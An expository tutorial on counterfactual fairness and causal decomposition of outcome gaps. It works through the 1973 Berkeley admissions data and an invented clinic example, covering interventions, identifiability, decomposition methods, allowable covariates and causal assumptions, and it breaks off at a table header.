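# Counterfactual fairness: estimating outcome rates in a hypothetical population from observed data

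## What is being estimated, and the terms it needs

Counterfactual fairness analysis estimates how often an outcome would occur in a population that differs from the observed one in a stated respect, usually to judge whether one group of people is at a disadvantage. The difference may lie in who receives a treatment, where people apply, or the race or sex of the people themselves. No dataset contains such a population, so an analyst has to work out its outcome rate from records of the actual one, together with assumptions about what causes what. (The name "counterfactual fairness" also belongs to one particular criterion, under which a person's prediction would be the same had their protected attribute been different.)

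Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for fall 1973 are the usual example. Among applicants to the six largest departments, Berkeley admitted 1,198 of 2,691 men (44.5%) and 557 of 1,835 women (30.4%). Suppose the women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions as the men, and each department had still admitted women at its actual rate for women. About 51.6% of the women would then have been admitted, more than the men's 44.5%.

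| Department | Men: admitted / applied | Women: admitted / applied | Women's admission rate | Share of men's applications | Rate × share, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 / 825 | 89 / 108 | 82.4% | 30.7% | 25.26 |
| B | 353 / 560 | 17 / 25 | 68.0% | 20.8% | 14.15 |
| C | 120 / 325 | 202 / 593 | 34.1% | 12.1% | 4.11 |
| D | 138 / 417 | 131 / 375 | 34.9% | 15.5% | 5.41 |
| E | 53 / 191 | 94 / 393 | 23.9% | 7.1% | 1.70 |
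| F | 22 / 373 | 24 / 341 | 7.0% | 13.9% | 0.98 |
| All six | 1,198 / 2,691 | 557 / 1,835 | 30.4% | 100% | 51.6 |

The last column is the whole calculation. Written as one line, it is

(0.307 × 0.824) + (0.208 × 0.680) + (0.121 × 0.341) + (0.155 × 0.349) + (0.071 × 0.239) + (0.139 × 0.070) = 0.516.

Applied to 1,835 women, that rate means about 947 admissions instead of 557. The number rises because departments A and B admitted most of their applicants and drew 51% of the men's applications but only 7% of the women's. The estimate therefore relies heavily on a small group, since about 39 of its 51.6 percentage points depend on admission rates calculated from 133 women, only 25 of them in department B. If B had admitted one more woman, the estimate would have risen by 0.8 points.

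The counts come from the University of Toronto's *Berkeley Graduate Admissions Data*. In every department, they agree with the rounded percentages that Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) printed for a statistics textbook in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*. Using only those rounded percentages would give 51.5%. The percentages are all rates, which are easy to confuse with odds. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* gives an odds ratio of 1.83 for the same counts and uses it to describe men as "almost twice as likely" to be admitted, but the ratio of the two admission rates is 1.47.

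The 51.6% describes only these six departments and is not an estimate for Berkeley as a whole. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) analyzed 12,763 applications across 101 departments, and these six received 4,526 of them. Campus-wide, Berkeley admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44.3%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (34.6%), a gap of 9.7 points, compared with 14.2 in the six departments. Freedman and colleagues call the subset typical of the campus, except that the bias looks worse in it. The six-department table does not appear in the 1975 article, and LSTbook's *UCB_applicants* (2025), the documentation for a teaching dataset, describes its origin as unclear.

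Using the full data, Bickel and colleagues estimated how many women would have been admitted if they had applied to the same departments but each department had admitted women at its overall rate for applicants of both sexes. They expected 1,432.9, about 60 fewer than the 1,493 actually admitted. This calculation changes admission decisions and holds applications fixed, whereas the 51.6% figure comes from changing applications and holding admission rates fixed. Freedman and colleagues use a third method, giving both sexes the department mix of all applicants combined, and get admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. All three results point in the same direction, but they are estimates of different things, and a phrase such as "the admission rate without the department effect" could describe any of them.

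### From the sum to a definition

The protected attribute, G, is the group characteristic for which fairness is being assessed, with G=1 for the disadvantaged group (here women) and G=0 for the comparison group (men). The outcome, Y, is 1 if the event of interest happens and 0 if it does not. The changed variable, Z, is the one whose distribution differs between the actual and the hypothetical population, here the department. Many problems also involve covariates, C, though the Berkeley table has none. These are other measured characteristics that were fixed before Z and may affect both Z and Y.

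The observed distribution, P, is the joint distribution of all the measured variables in the population that supplied the data. It holds every rate that an analyst could tabulate with unlimited records of the same kind. The women's actual admission rate is one such rate, and it breaks up by department:

P(Y=1 | G=1) = Σ_z P(Z=z | G=1) × P(Y=1 | Z=z, G=1).

The vertical bar means "among those with", and Σ_z means "add up over all values of z". The Berkeley calculation keeps the second factor and replaces the first with a new distribution, q(z), which in this case is the men's distribution, P(Z=z | G=0). When the new distribution depends on covariates, it is written q(z|c).

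A hypothetical population is the observed population after one stated change to how one variable is distributed, with everything else generated by the same process as before. An analyst needs a model of how the values arise to apply this last condition, because a table of observed frequencies does not show which of them would stay the same if applicants went elsewhere.

A structural causal model is a set of equations that describe how each variable is produced from its causes and from unmeasured background factors. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) define it as the background variables U, the variables V that the model explains, one function for each variable in V, and a probability distribution over U. Each person corresponds to one setting of U. Running the functions for every person and counting the results produces the observed distribution. The functions stay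 the same unless someone intervenes on them.

Their illustration reduces Berkeley to two departments, with Z=1 for sciences and Z=0 for arts and humanities. With G=1 for women, and with each U an independent random number between 0 and 1, the equations are:

- G = 1 if U_G < 0.5, and 0 otherwise
- Z = 1 if U_Z < 0.5 + λ(1 − G), and 0 otherwise
- Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + α(1 − G) + βZ, and 0 otherwise

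Here λ is the extra tendency of men to apply to science departments, β is the advantage of applying there, and α is any advantage that men get directly in the decision. Plečko and Bareinboim interpret U_Z as a person's natural inclination toward science and U_Y as the impression left at an interview. The gap between men's and women's admission rates is α + λβ. Setting α=0, β=0.7 and λ=0.2 gives 0.14, the gap in the six departments. The model's admission rates, 59% for men and 45% for women, are well off the actual rates, so it is useful for teaching but doesn't describe Berkeley.

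A causal graph represents such a model without its numbers, using an arrow from each variable to those it may directly affect. The admissions graph has the arrows G → Z, G → Y and Z → Y, and it remains correct even if α is zero and the committees ignore sex altogether. Leaving out an arrow is the stronger assumption, because it rules out a direct effect. A dashed, two-headed arrow conventionally connects two variables that share an unmeasured cause.

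### Interventions and potential outcomes

An intervention, written do(Z=z), replaces the equation for Z with the constant z, so that Z's usual causes no longer determine it. Under do(Z=1), everyone in the two-department model applies to science, and the women's admission rate becomes 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. The Berkeley question uses a stochastic intervention, which replaces the equation for Z with a random draw from q instead of a constant. Giving women the men's 70% chance of applying to science raises their admission rate in the model from 0.45 to 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.59.

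The potential outcome Y(z) is the value that Y would take for a person if Z were set to z. Take a woman in the same model whose interview impression is U_Y = 0.3. Her Y(1) is 1, because 0.3 is below 0.8, and her Y(0) is 0, because 0.3 is not below 0.1. She would get into the science department and be turned away from the other. Real records would contain only the result for the department she chose. Averages of potential outcomes are easier to come by than individual pairs of them, and an average is all that a rate requires:

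hypothetical rate for group 1 = Σ_z q(z) × P(Y(z)=1 | G=1).

With covariates, the same average is taken within each kind of person first:

hypothetical rate for group 1 = Σ_c P(C=c | G=1) × Σ_z q(z|c) × P(Y(z)=1 | C=c, G=1).

This is the quantity to be estimated. The Berkeley sum had P(Y=1 | Z=z, G=1) where the definition has P(Y(z)=1 | G=1). The first is the admission rate among women who applied to department z. The second is the rate that would result if all the women applied there, including those who applied elsewhere. The two can differ, for instance if applicants to different departments differ in unmeasured ways.

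A confounder is a common cause of Z and Y, which makes their association differ from the effect of Z on Y. A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. Department is a mediator between sex and admission because sex influences where people apply, which in turn influences whether they get in. Whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator depends on its position in the graph and on which effect is being studied. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) gives an example with both, about scores that predict reoffending.

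In that paper's causal graph, race is the protected attribute, birthplace is a confounder of race and the score, and prior criminal record is a mediator between race and the score.

### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every causal model that fits both the assumptions and the observed distribution. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) states that a quantity is not identifiable if two models with the same graph and the same observed probabilities give different values for it.

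The two-department model supplies such a pair. Suppose the university had recorded only sex and admission. One candidate model is the one above, with α=0, β=0.7 and λ=0.2. In a rival model, the committees admit 59% of men and 45% of women whichever department they apply to. Both models fit the three-arrow graph and produce the same records, so more records of sex and admission would not help anyone choose between them. Yet if women applied as men do, their admission rate would be 59% in the first model and 45% in the second.

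Recording the department would distinguish the two models, because the first implies that science departments admit 80% of women and the others 10%, while the rival implies 45% in both. If Z and Y have no unmeasured common cause and every department that q uses has some women applicants, all models that fit the graph and the records give the same hypothetical rate. Identifiability thus depends on which variables the data include and which arrows the analyst is willing to leave out of the graph. A larger sample makes the estimate of an identifiable rate more precise, but it doesn't affect whether the rate is identifiable. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a general theorem that observational data alone almost never determine the distribution of potential outcomes, so some assumptions are unavoidable.

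Other fairness criteria need no causal model, because an analyst can check them using only the observed distribution. Demographic parity requires the same rate of a prediction or decision in each group, so the 14.2-point gap in the six departments violates it whatever the cause. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, so an analyst compares the groups' predictions separately among people for whom the event happened and people for whom it did not.

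### A constructed example: the clinic

The Berkeley data have no covariates, and nobody knows the true causal model behind them. An invented clinic example avoids both problems. The clinic sees 1,000 people from each group. C=1 means a person's illness is severe, and C=0 means it is mild. Z=1 means the clinic treats the person. Y=1 means a bad outcome, so a high rate is undesirable here, unlike in the admissions case.

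| Group | Illness | People | Treated | Bad outcomes, treated | Bad outcomes, untreated | All bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G=1 | Severe | 600 | 300 (0.5) | 120 (0.4) | 210 (0.7) | 330 |
| G=1 | Mild | 400 | 120 (0.3) | 12 (0.1) | 56 (0.2) | 68 |
| G=0 | Severe | 400 | 320 (0.8) | 128 (0.4) | 56 (0.7) | 184 |
| G=0 | Mild | 600 | 300 (0.5) | 30 (0.1) | 60 (0.2) | 90 |

The figures in parentheses are rates. For group 1, the observed rate of bad outcomes is

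0.6 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7) + 0.4 × (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.330 + 0.068 = 0.398,

and for group 0 it is

0.4 × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) + 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.184 + 0.090 = 0.274.

The gap is 0.124, or 124 more bad outcomes per 1,000 people in group 1 than in group 0. It arises because severe illness is more common in group 1 and because the clinic treats group 1 less often at either level of severity. Overall, the clinic treats 42% of group 1 and 62% of group 0. People with the same severity and the same treatment do equally well in both groups, so the graph needs no direct arrow from G to Y.

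Severity is a confounder because it affects both who gets treatment and how they fare. In group 1, 31.4% of treated people have a bad outcome (132 of 420), against 45.9% of untreated people (266 of 580). This difference of 14.4 points understates the effect of treatment because the clinic treats severe cases more often. By construction, no unmeasured factor affects both treatment and outcome, so the observed rates within each level of severity match those an intervention would produce. Treating everyone in group 1 would give a bad-outcome rate of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28, and treating no one would give 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50. Treatment therefore lowers the group's rate by 22 points.

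## Choosing the hypothetical population

Treating everyone in the clinic's group 1 would give a bad-outcome rate of 0.28, and treating no one would give 0.50. Neither figure shows what would happen if the clinic treated the two groups alike. "Alike" can mean more than one thing, and each meaning defines a different hypothetical population. To make the question precise, an analyst has to decide which variable changes, what its new distribution is, which covariates that distribution may depend on, and which later variables change as a result.

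In the clinic example, the changed variable is treatment. Severity keeps its observed distribution because it comes before treatment, while the outcome comes after treatment and responds to it. Real data usually include other variables between treatment and outcome. For example, treated patients might come back for more check-ups. If the analyst lets check-ups respond to treatment, the estimate includes the full effect of treatment. Holding check-ups at their observed level would leave out any benefit that treatment provides through them.

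### Four versions of the clinic question

The table gives four rules for treating the 1,000 people in group 1. Group 0 stays as it is, with a bad-outcome rate of 0.274.

| Rule for group 1 | Severe cases treated | Mild cases treated | Total treated | Bad-outcome rate | Gap from group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed practice | 300 | 120 | 420 | 0.398 | 0.124 |
| Treat everyone | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 0.280 | 0.006 |
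| Treat 62% at random (group 0's overall rate) | 372 | 248 | 620 | 0.364 | 0.090 |
| Treat at group 0's rate for each severity | 480 | 200 | 680 | 0.336 | 0.062 |
| Treat 42% at random (group 1's own overall rate) | 252 | 168 | 420 | 0.408 | 0.134 |

The last three rates come from these calculations:

- 62% at random: 0.62 × 0.280 + 0.38 × 0.500 = 0.364
- group 0's rates by severity: 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) + 0.4 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.336
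- 42% at random: 0.42 × 0.280 + 0.58 × 0.500 = 0.408

Treating everyone is do(Z=1), and the other three rules are stochastic interventions. A fixed value is the easiest intervention to define, but it is often unlike anything an institution would do. Here it nearly eliminates the gap, because everyone in one group is treated while 38% of the other group go untreated. If the clinic treated everyone in both groups, the rates would be 0.280 and 0.220, a gap of 0.060.

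The 62% rule copies the clinic's overall treatment rate for group 0, while the by-severity rule copies its rate at each level of severity. Group 0's overall rate is only 62% because most of its members have mild illness, which the clinic treats less often. Applying group 0's rate at each severity level to group 1 means treating 68% of group 1. Per 1,000 people, the by-severity rule produces 27.6 fewer bad outcomes than the 62% rule. The 60 additional treatments account for 13.2 of that reduction, and directing treatment toward severe cases accounts for the other 14.4.

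The by-severity rule halves the observed gap. Under this rule, both groups have a bad-outcome rate of 0.46 among severe cases and 0.15 among mild ones. The remaining gap of 0.062 arises because 60% of group 1 has severe illness, compared with 40% of group 0.

### Why reshuffling treatment changes the rate

The last rule treats as many people as the clinic does now, yet the bad-outcome rate rises from 0.398 to 0.408. The clinic currently treats 50% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones. A random draw that ignores severity treats 42% of each group, which moves 48 treatments from severe patients to mild ones. Treatment prevents 30 bad outcomes per 100 severe patients but only 10 per 100 mild patients, so each treatment moved adds 0.2 bad outcomes on average, for a total of 9.6.

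Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, give a general expression for this difference. Write τ = Y(1) − Y(0) for the effect of treatment on one person. Then, within a group,

observed rate = average of Y(0) + P(Z=1) × average of τ + Cov(Z, τ).

The covariance, Cov(Z, τ), measures the extent to which treatment goes to the people whose outcomes it changes most. Drawing Z at random sets the covariance to zero and doesn't change the other terms. In group 1, the first two terms come to 0.500 − 0.42 × 0.22 = 0.4076, and the covariance is −0.0096. It is negative because the outcome is a harm and the clinic directs treatment toward the people who benefit most from it.

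If q depended on severity, the effect would disappear. Redrawing treatment at group 1's own rates of 50% for severe cases and 30% for mild ones gives 0.398 again. Leaving a covariate out of q therefore removes any good targeting the institution was doing on that covariate, as well as any unfair targeting.

### Other new distributions and ways of assigning them

The new distribution can be pooled across groups instead of taken from group 0. *The Causal Impact of Segregation on a Disparity* (Lundberg, 2025) uses a pooled distribution to study how occupational segregation contributes to racial gaps in health. The data followed 244,224 employed Americans without a work-limiting disability and recorded whether they reported one a year later. In the hypothetical population, people of every race enter each of 451 occupations at the overall rate for their level of education. The Black–white gap in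 new disabilities falls from 0.59 to 0.35 percentage points, a 41% reduction. The article gives the reduction as 61%, which doesn't match those figures and lies outside its own confidence interval of 27% to 56%.

A pooled rule changes both groups. Lundberg estimates that new disabilities would become slightly more common among white workers, who would take on riskier jobs. In the clinic, the pooled rule treats 62% of severe cases and 42% of mild ones in each group. Group 1's bad-outcome rate falls to 0.372 and group 0's rises from 0.274 to 0.300, leaving a gap of 0.071. The pooled rule uses the 1,040 treatments the clinic already provides, whereas bringing group 1 up to group 0's rates by severity requires 260 more. A clinic with no spare capacity might find the pooled rule more informative, even though part of the gap closes because group 0's outcomes get worse.

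Equalizing treatment can also widen a gap. Hispanic workers in Lundberg's data reported fewer new disabilities than white workers despite holding more dangerous jobs. Assigning both groups to occupations equally would widen that gap by an estimated 77%, though the interval runs from −10% to 263%. So a change in the size of a gap is a poor measure of fairness unless the analyst also says who was at a disadvantage and in what respect.

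A random draw is only one way to give a group a new distribution. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023), in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, keep each person's rank instead. In their credit example, a woman whose loan request is at the 30th percentile among women of her age gets the amount at the 30th percentile among men of that age. This preserves differences between individuals that a random draw would not. Bothmann and colleagues use men as the reference group but consider women, or something in between, equally valid. In their experiments, switching the reference mainly shifted everyone's predicted values up or down.

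An analyst can also apply a fixed rule to the values people already have. *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* examines one for grant reviews at the US National Institutes of Health. The rule changes scores for the investigator and the research environment to 1 if they are at or below a threshold and to 5 if they are above it. The study compares how often proposals from Black and white researchers would reach panel discussion under this rule. Because the rule uses no random draws or values from another group, it resembles an administrative reform more closely than a draw from q does.

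All of these calculations assume that the rest of the process stays the same, which becomes less plausible as more people change at once. In Lundberg's example, a large number of white workers enter roofing and might use their political power to win better safety rules, making the job less dangerous. The estimates therefore describe what would happen to a few individuals under the new rule and don't predict how a reorganized labor market would look.

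### From accounting to causal decomposition

Researchers calculated outcome rates for hypothetical populations long before they gave those rates a causal definition. In 1955 Kitagawa published a way to decompose the difference between two populations' rates, and in 1973 Oaxaca and Blinder separately published methods for decomposing wage gaps. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, acknowledge that Kitagawa came first but find that the approaches coincide only in special cases. *Decomposing Inequalities using Machine Learning* (2025) credits all three and describes the decomposition as still widely used.

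Oaxaca–Blinder fits a linear regression of the outcome on the measured characteristics X in each group. Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, give the standard formula. With a for the intercepts, b for the slopes, a bar for an average, and k numbering the characteristics, it is

Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀ = (a₁ − a₀) + Σ_k X̄₁ₖ(b₁ₖ − b₀ₖ) + Σ_k (X̄₁ₖ − X̄₀ₖ)b₀ₖ.

Economists call the last sum the "explained" part of the gap because it comes from differences in the groups' characteristics. The rest is the "unexplained" part, which comes from differences in outcome rates between the groups among people with the same characteristics. The formula also works with the groups' roles exchanged, but the split usually changes.

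A "detailed" decomposition singles out one characteristic. According to Jackson, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications*, the Oaxaca–Blinder rate for group 1 with group 0's average level of Z is

P(Y=1 | G=1) + b_Z × [P(Z=1 | G=0) − P(Z=1 | G=1)],

where b_Z is the slope for Z in group 1's regression. In the clinic, a regression on treatment and severity gives a slope of −0.228, and the formula gives 0.398 − 0.228 × 0.20 = 0.352. None of the four versions in the table has that rate. The regression assumes that treatment helps severe and mild patients equally, so its single slope is a blend of two different effects. Leaving severity out of the regression changes the slope to −0.144 and the result to 0.369.

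If the formula is read as a causal claim, it gives no reason for choosing one regression over the other. Analysts usually treat Z like every other characteristic. Jackson and colleagues point out that analysts don't select the other characteristics because they confound Z and Y, and may even include consequences of Z. Yu and Elwert show that the part for Z matches one of their causal quantities only if the other characteristics account for all confounding and the linear regressions are correct. Fortin and colleagues likewise caution that decomposition results don't generally have a causal interpretation. Their example is a calculation that uses existing non-union wages to estimate average wages without unions, although abolishing unions would probably change those wages too.

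A 1996 method by DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux removed the need for a linear regression. According to course notes from MIT, it reweights people in one population to match the distribution of characteristics in another. Each person's weight is the ratio of the two distributions at that person's characteristics. Reweighting the Berkeley women this way gives their 51.6% admission rate. Each of the 25 women who applied to department B counts about 15 times, because B drew 20.8% of the men's applications and 1.4% of the women's. The method also gives the whole hypothetical distribution of an outcome as well as its average, which mattered to economists studying the growth of wage inequality.

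Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, started from the intervention instead. They reanalyzed a US survey that followed people who were 14 to 22 years old in 1979. By 2006 or 2007, the Black–white gap in log hourly wages was 0.41, meaning that Black workers earned about a third less. The hypothetical changes concerned childhood socioeconomic status and scores on a test taken in youth:

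- Giving Black participants the white distribution of childhood status, and letting test scores respond, reduced the gap to 0.30, a 26% cut.
- Giving them the white distribution of test scores, with childhood status left as it was, reduced it to 0.14, or by 66%.
- Equalizing both reduced it to 0.11, or by 74%.

Jackson and VanderWeele also equalized test scores only among people with the same childhood status. This reduced the gap by 65%, but that gap was the 0.30 that remains between Black and white participants who grew up in similar circumstances, so the 65% and the 66% are different findings. The estimates are also imprecise. The 0.14 has a standard error of 0.10, so the survey data barely distinguish equalizing test scores alone from equalizing both variables.

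*The Gap-Closing Estimand* (Lundberg, 2024) gave sociologists a general name for such quantities. A gap-closing estimand is how much a gap between social categories would shrink if an intervention equalized a treatment, such as access to college. Because the intervention changes only the treatment, researchers don't have to settle whether anyone can intervene on a category such as race or sex.

Yu and Elwert object that equalizing by random draw combines separate mechanisms. They divide the observed gap into four parts. For the clinic, with signs set so that positive numbers widen the gap, the parts are:

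- baseline, 0.100: the gap if nobody received treatment
- prevalence, 0.044: group 1 gets treatment less often
- effect, −0.025: treatment helps group 1 more on average, because more of its members are severely ill
- selection, 0.005: the clinic targets treatment less effectively in group 1

Treating 62% of group 1 at random lowers its bad-outcome rate by 0.034. More treatment lowers the rate by 0.044, but abandoning the existing targeting raises it by 0.010. The 0.034 therefore understates the effect of the group's lower treatment rate. This problem is smaller when q depends on severity, because treatment in the clinic is unrelated to benefit among equally ill patients. Real doctors may notice things that aren't recorded, so a random draw within recorded severity could still lose some of their targeting.

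### Which differences count as fair

Whether q should depend on severity is partly a moral question. In *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, Jackson (2019) calls a covariate "allowable" if differences that arise from it are fair. The analyst makes this judgment once for comparing outcomes and once for assigning Z. The comparison of outcomes adjusts for outcome-allowable covariates, which also enter the rule for assigning Z. Other covariates may be allowable only for assigning Z. Non-allowable covariates may still be needed to control for confounding, but they are not used to define the gap or the new distribution.

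In Jackson's main example, Black patients have worse control of high blood pressure than white patients, and the hypothetical change is to doctors' decisions to step up treatment. Jackson treats age and sex as outcome-allowable, blood pressure and diabetes as fair reasons for treatment decisions but not for a gap in outcomes, and education and private insurance as fair reasons for neither. Under the resulting rule, doctors step up treatment for Black patients as often as for white patients of the same age and sex with the same blood pressure and diabetes status.

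Adjusting for a covariate requires a standard population, which supplies the covariate distribution for comparing both groups' outcomes. Suppose severity is outcome-allowable in the clinic, and group 1's observed bad-outcome rate exceeds group 0's by 0.09 among severe cases and by 0.02 among mild ones. If both groups had group 1's mix of severity (60% severe), the gap would be 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.062. It would be 0.048 with group 0's mix (40% severe) and 0.055 with the pooled mix (50% severe). Jackson uses the pooled population as the standard but allows for using either group's instead.

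These judgments change the answer considerably, as the clinic shows when group 1 gets treatment according to group 0's practice:

| Severity is a fair reason for differences in | Gap before | Gap after | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither treatment nor outcomes | 0.124 | 0.090 | 28% |
| Treatment only | 0.124 | 0.062 | 50% |
| Treatment and outcomes (pooled standard) | 0.055 | 0 | 100% |

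Every row uses the same data and causal model. In the last row, unequal treatment appears to be the whole problem because the comparison leaves out group 1's higher rate of severe illness.

Methods that divide up the variance of an outcome, such as those discussed in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions* (Saarela and Karvanen, 2026), involve a similar choice. The order in which variables enter changes the causal question. In the clinic, group accounts for 0.0038 of the variance in outcomes if it enters before severity, but only 0.0010 if severity enters first, as a fair source of difference.

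Analysts often make these choices without noticing, because standard methods build them in. Jackson worked out what several of these methods would imply for the blood pressure example, which has six covariates: age, sex, education, insurance, diabetes and initial blood pressure. Jackson included mediation and path-specific methods, which trace differences along chosen routes in the causal graph.

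| Method | Treated as fair for outcomes | Treated as fair for treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Oaxaca–Blinder | None | None |
| Reweighted Oaxaca–Blinder | None | All six |
| Mediation analysis | All six | All six |
| Path-specific effects, most versions | Age, sex | Age, sex |
| Path-specific effects, another version | Age, sex | All six |
| Jackson's proposal | Age, sex | Age, sex, diabetes, blood pressure |

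Few doctors would defend a policy of assigning treatment without regard to clinical need, as the linear method does, or of letting treatment depend on private insurance, as methods that treat all six covariates as fair would.

### Who should decide

Jackson offers several grounds for deciding which covariates are allowable. One is whether anyone could change the covariate or counteract its effects. Another is the purpose of the analysis. A third is the "social contract", meaning shared norms about how to distribute a good, such as the norm that medical care should follow medical need. The US Institute of Medicine's definition of a disparity in care follows this norm by excluding differences due to health needs or preferences. To apply this definition, *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* balances health status between groups but leaves each group's socioeconomic status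 as it is.

These grounds can conflict. Severity could count as part of the unfair gap because earlier barriers to care may explain why more people in group 1 are severely ill, and good care can partly make up for a poor starting point. But if a regulator used the unadjusted gap to rank clinics, those serving sicker populations would look worse and might avoid patients who are hard to treat. Jackson therefore accepts adjustment for existing illness in performance assessments, even where a study of health inequality could reasonably leave it out.

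Jackson recommends leaving innate characteristics, such as age, unadjusted mainly when the marginalized group is worse off on them. In the example, Black patients are typically younger than white patients, and blood pressure is harder to control at older ages, so leaving age unadjusted would hide part of the unfair gap. Jackson's rule protects against overlooking an injustice, but under it, whether a difference counts as fair depends partly on which group it favors. A critic could reasonably object that the rule tends to produce the larger gap.

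The reasons for letting analysts decide are mostly practical. They know what the data measure and which variables come before treatment, and if they don't choose, their software's default will apply. They can also separate the moral judgment from the control of confounding. *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* does this for trials by balancing one set of covariates across social groups and another across treatment arms.

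But statistical training gives nobody special authority over what is fair. An analyst who chooses after seeing the results could also report that equal treatment would remove 28%, 50% or 100% of the clinic's gap, with a respectable argument for each. Jackson and colleagues see explicit choices as a way to make the analysis transparent to the people with a stake in it, but disclosing a choice afterward still leaves it with the analyst. It would be better for patients and the officials responsible for the clinic to choose the allowable covariates before anyone calculates a rate. The analyst would explain what each choice implies and report the main alternatives alongside the chosen one.

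## When the data determine the rate

Agreeing on a hypothetical population settles what to estimate, but the clinic's records may still be unable to supply the number. Nobody has watched the clinic treat group 1 at group 0's rates for each severity. The figure of 0.336 comes from taking the outcome rates of patients who did or did not get treatment and applying them to patients who would switch from one to the other. If certain assumptions hold, this is sound, and the rate for group g is

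rate for group g = Σ_c Σ_z P(Y=1 | Z=z, C=c, G=g) × q(z|c) × P(C=c | G=g).

The first and last factors come from the records, and the analyst supplies the middle one, the new distribution.

### Deriving the formula

The derivation starts from the definition of the hypothetical rate:

Σ_c P(C=c | G=g) × Σ_z q(z|c) × P(Y(z)=1 | C=c, G=g).

This expression already relies on a random draw that depends only on severity, so the patients who draw treatment are typical of equally ill patients. We still need to replace the potential outcome Y(z), which the records show for only some patients, with the recorded outcome Y.

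Step 1 assumes no unmeasured confounding of Z and Y given C:

P(Y(z)=1 | C=c, G=g) = P(Y(z)=1 | Z=z, C=c, G=g).

Under the new rule, the clinic would treat 480 of group 1's 600 severe patients, 180 more than it does now. Step 1 assumes that those 180 would do as well under treatment as the 300 who already get it. That would be wrong if doctors were using unrecorded signs to pick the severe patients most likely to respond.

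Step 2 requires positivity, because the right-hand side of step 1 has no meaning unless some people of that kind have Z=z:

P(Z=z | C=c, G=g) > 0 wherever q(z|c) and P(C=c | G=g) are both above zero.

Step 3 uses consistency, the assumption that a person who actually has Z=z shows the outcome Y(z):

P(Y(z)=1 | Z=z, C=c, G=g) = P(Y=1 | Z=z, C=c, G=g).

Substituting this into the definition gives the formula. The analyst has to use outcome rates for each severity even when q ignores severity, as it does under the rule that treats 62% of group 1 at random.

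### Where positivity and consistency fail

Suppose the clinic had never treated a mild case in group 1. The by-severity rule would treat 200 such patients, but the clinic would have no record of how they fare when treated. Depending on that missing rate, the answer could be anywhere from 0.316 to 0.516. An analyst could use the rate of 0.1 from group 0's treated mild patients, but only by assuming that mild patients in both groups respond alike to treatment.

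Treating 80% of severe cases and no mild ones avoids the problem, because the resulting outcome rate, 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.356, does not depend on the missing rate. Jackson and colleagues therefore require positivity only at the values of Z that the new distribution uses, and describe their conditions as somewhat weaker than the standard ones. They also require overlap in the other direction, because group 0's treatment rate for severe cases would be undefined if group 0 had no severe patients.

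Berkeley's full data raise the same difficulty. Of the 101 departments that Bickel and colleagues studied, 16 either had no women applicants or rejected nobody. Women made up 2% of applicants to mechanical engineering. A campus-wide version of the 51.6% calculation would need women's admission rates in every department that men applied to, including any with no women applicants.

Consistency can fail when one value of Z covers several different conditions. The clinic's treated patients may have received a full course from experienced staff, while the additional patients would get a shorter course from new staff. The recorded rate of 0.4 would then have been measured under a different treatment from the one the additional patients would get. Splitting Z into "full course" and "short course" would restore consistency, but positivity would fail if nobody in the records had taken the short course.

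### Why outcome rates must survive the change

The formula applies outcome rates from the observed population to the hypothetical one, so it is valid only if those rates stay the same when the distribution of Z changes. Structural causal models assume this, but a real clinic's or university's past records may not show whether it holds there.

The notation Y(z) already assumes that a person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* lists this absence of interference as part of the "stable unit treatment value assumption". A contagious illness would violate it, because each patient's outcome would also depend on who else was treated. If the clinic treated 680 people in group 1 instead of 420, untreated patients would meet fewer infectious people, and their bad-outcome rates would probably fall below the recorded 0.7 and 0.2. One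 remedy is to use whole clinics as the units and compare those that treat different shares of their patients, which requires data from many clinics.

The assumption also fails when applicants compete for scarce places. In the Berkeley calculation, about 563 women apply to department A instead of 108, and the department still admits 82.4% of them. Including men, the department would have to admit 976 people, but it actually admitted 601. Admissions across the six departments would rise from 1,755 to 2,145.

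Suppose instead that each department fills the same number of places and scales its admission rates for men and women by the same factor. If women then applied as men do, their admission rate would be 41.1% rather than 51.6%, and the men's rate would fall from 44.5% to 37.2%. Women would still do better than men, but their gain over the actual 30.4% would be about half as large. Like Lundberg's estimates for occupations, the 51.6% figure therefore applies when a few women apply as men do, not when all women do.

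### Two models that fit the same records

Unmeasured confounding is harder to spot than a missing category, because the records look complete. Suppose the clinic's database has lost the severity column.

The true model, in which severity affects both treatment and outcome, fits the remaining data. So does a rival model in which nothing affects both. In the rival model, the clinic treats a randomly chosen 42% of patients, and the probability of a bad outcome is 0.314 for treated patients and 0.459 for untreated ones.

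| Group 1 | Model with hidden severity | Model with no confounder |
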